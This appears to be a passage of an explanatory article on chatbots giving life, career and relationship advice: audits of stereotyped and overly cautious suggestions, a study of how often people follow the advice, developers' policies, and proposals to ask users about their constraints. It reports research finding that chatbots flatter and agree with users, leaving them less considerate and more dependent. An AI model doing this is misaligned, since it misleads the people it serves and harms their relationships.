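One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour and told her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano responded that her frustration was understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

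Van Nuenen argues that the models recognise harm but hold back from telling people to act on it, however clear the case is. His figures support the claim about recognising harm better than the claim about holding back. The models became more direct in serious cases, with their average rising from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the clearest ones, though both were about half the corresponding figure for Reddit. The gap in points widened partly because he had picked the clearest posts for their comments about leaving, which guaranteed a high figure for Reddit.

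The Reddit comments are not a neutral standard either, because voting on the forum rewards blunt verdicts by strangers who have heard one side. Van Nuenen points out that the commenters' advice to leave assumes that the person has her own money and somewhere to go. In the language of recourse, they treat leaving as an action with hardly any cost. The models' advice to talk helps only if the husband is willing to change, which she can't control. Asking her to see his side also makes her responsible for fixing his behavior. Before suggesting either course, a good adviser would ask whether she has any money, where she could stay, and whether it would be safe to raise the subject with him.

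Chatbots, like people, also tend to suggest adding things rather than removing them. *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) reports eight studies of mental health advice, comparing suggestions to start or do more of something with suggestions to stop or do less. People suggested adding far more often and rated it as more effective and more feasible. According to the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), the same was true when participants advised friends or themselves, and ChatGPT's advice was also mostly about doing more.

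Whether a chatbot suggests adding or removing activities matters most to people with little time. A carer who asks how to feel less exhausted may be told to try yoga, keep a journal and go to bed earlier, when dropping her brother's share of the work is what would help. Each suggestion looks easy, but none accounts for the time the others take. Adelina suggests that chatbots should explore what a person could remove from their life. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* cites research in which people chose subtraction more often when their instructions mentioned it, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

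A third tendency is to agree with the user. Born and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that chatbots that readily agree with people make them less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot. If a user has quarrelled with her sister and calls her impossible, the chatbot may not suggest apologising, although an apology is one of the few changes entirely within the user's control.

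### How often people follow the advice

This matters because many people say they follow chatbots' advice. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran an experiment with 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported that they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

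People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still followed the advice, and more than 60% did so when the recommended step was especially consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. Younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were the most likely to follow the advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers or counted steps they would have taken anyway.

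People who followed the advice ended up no better off than the control group, who chatted about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about it. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice on hobbies, so it may only show that motivated people are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

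The experiment covers one short conversation with people who were mostly not in crisis. A filter removed potentially harmful messages, which made up 0.09% of the total and would otherwise have reached 22 participants. The experiment doesn't show what happens to someone who consults a chatbot every evening for a year, or how the advice would compare with a friend's.

It also tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which newer models have long since overtaken. Shailya and colleagues used much smaller models of a similar age. Van Nuenen chose small models to save money, and the model identifier he lists for DeepSeek belongs to an older version than the one he names in his text. More recent audits by Born and colleagues and by Adamczyk and colleagues still found clear differences. Newer models don't seem to be free of the problem just because they are newer. Of the four models that Born and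 colleagues compared, the oldest, Llama 3.3, had the smallest salary gap. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but an operator that switches to a newer model will have to test it again.

### What developers want chatbots to do

Some of the caution that van Nuenen measured is probably deliberate. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that when someone asks ChatGPT whether to break up with a boyfriend, it should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons rather than give a straight answer. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. Van Nuenen's experiments also suggest that the models can be blunter but hold back by default. When he told them to answer like a commenter on the forum, the gap in advice to leave shrank by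 38%.

Leaving the decision to the user protects her from confident advice by a chatbot that knows little about her. But if her husband is monitoring her phone, a chatbot that defers to her may not tell her clearly that she is in danger and free to leave. It could tell her this, and explain how to get help safely, while still letting her decide whether to go.

A rule against deciding for people also doesn't cover how a chatbot selects or ranks their options. The models that Born and colleagues tested ranked parental leave higher and shares lower for women, though none told a woman to put her family first. A woman could ignore the order, but she can't choose to negotiate for something that never occurred to her, or see that a man got a different list. An employer, by contrast, has the records to compare what it offers men and women.

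The AMS set narrower rules. Kocher said the agency never meant the chatbot to answer questions about benefit claims or residence permits, or to replace a human adviser. This keeps it away from subjects where a wrong answer could cost someone her income. But choosing an occupation is also an important decision, and a jobseeker who believes the chatbot's suggestion may see no need to ask an adviser.

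### Asking about limits first

Researchers who study recourse have proposed asking people what they can change before a program advises them. A chatbot seems well suited to this because it can ask in ordinary language and handle answers that don't fit a form. Kocher (2024) wrote in a second reply to parliament that the Austrian chatbot was designed to ask follow-up questions to help users clarify what they were looking for.

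The audits indirectly support the idea. If models use labels to fill gaps in what they know, giving them the missing facts should make them rely less on stereotypes, and Adamczyk and colleagues found that grades and attendance had this effect. But a student's grades don't show what she can afford or how many hours she has to work after school. The models in that study also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not ask questions.

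Luettgau and colleagues came closer to a direct test. All their participants answered questions about themselves and their problem before the conversation, but the researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot could see the answers. When it could, 77.7% of people followed the advice, compared with 73.6% when it couldn't, and they felt slightly better at the follow-up. This is likely because the advice suited their lives better. However, the effect was small, and the answers included demographic details as well as people's circumstances. The chatbot could have used those details to make practical suggestions or stereotyped ones, and people might have followed either kind.

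A fuller test would compare three versions of the same request. In the first, a woman gives only her sex and age. In the second, she adds that she has to collect her children at three o'clock. In the third, she starts with only her sex and age, but the chatbot asks about her limits before suggesting anything. Researchers would repeat all three with a man. If asking works, a man and a woman who both have to collect their children at three should get the same suggestions, and so should a man and a woman who don't.

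The Austrian repair instead removed personal facts from the question. That is reasonable for sex, which rarely affects which jobs a person could do. It is riskier for children or a disability. "I have two children" shouldn't lead to a job in a nursery, but it may be the user's way of explaining that she can't work nights. A program that deletes the sentence avoids the stereotype but loses that limit. It could avoid the stereotype and still learn about the limit by asking whether the children affect the hours she can work.

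Asking users about their limits also conflicts with privacy. When the Austrian chatbot started, it sent every question to OpenAI's servers outside the European Union. Mader wants services like this to warn users not to enter personal data. A user who follows that warning can still state her limits without giving the reasons for them. She can say, for instance, that she needs a job within half an hour of home that involves no heavy lifting.

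The order of the steps matters too. For a salary negotiation, a chatbot could show everybody the same 25 terms, explain what each is worth, and only then ask which ones the person wants to drop. A mother who cares most about flexible hours would still put them at the top of her list, but only after seeing the shares and the relocation money. Starting with the questions might bring back the old problem if the chatbot asked women about childcare and men about ambition.

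People can also underestimate what they could do, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users is unlikely to detect this. If the 58-year-old woman says she is too old to train for anything, it could tell her how long a suitable course takes, what it costs, and how many people over 50 found work after taking it. Mader expects human advisers to remain better at this for some years, because they can sense when to ask again. But many people will ask a chatbot at home and never see an adviser.
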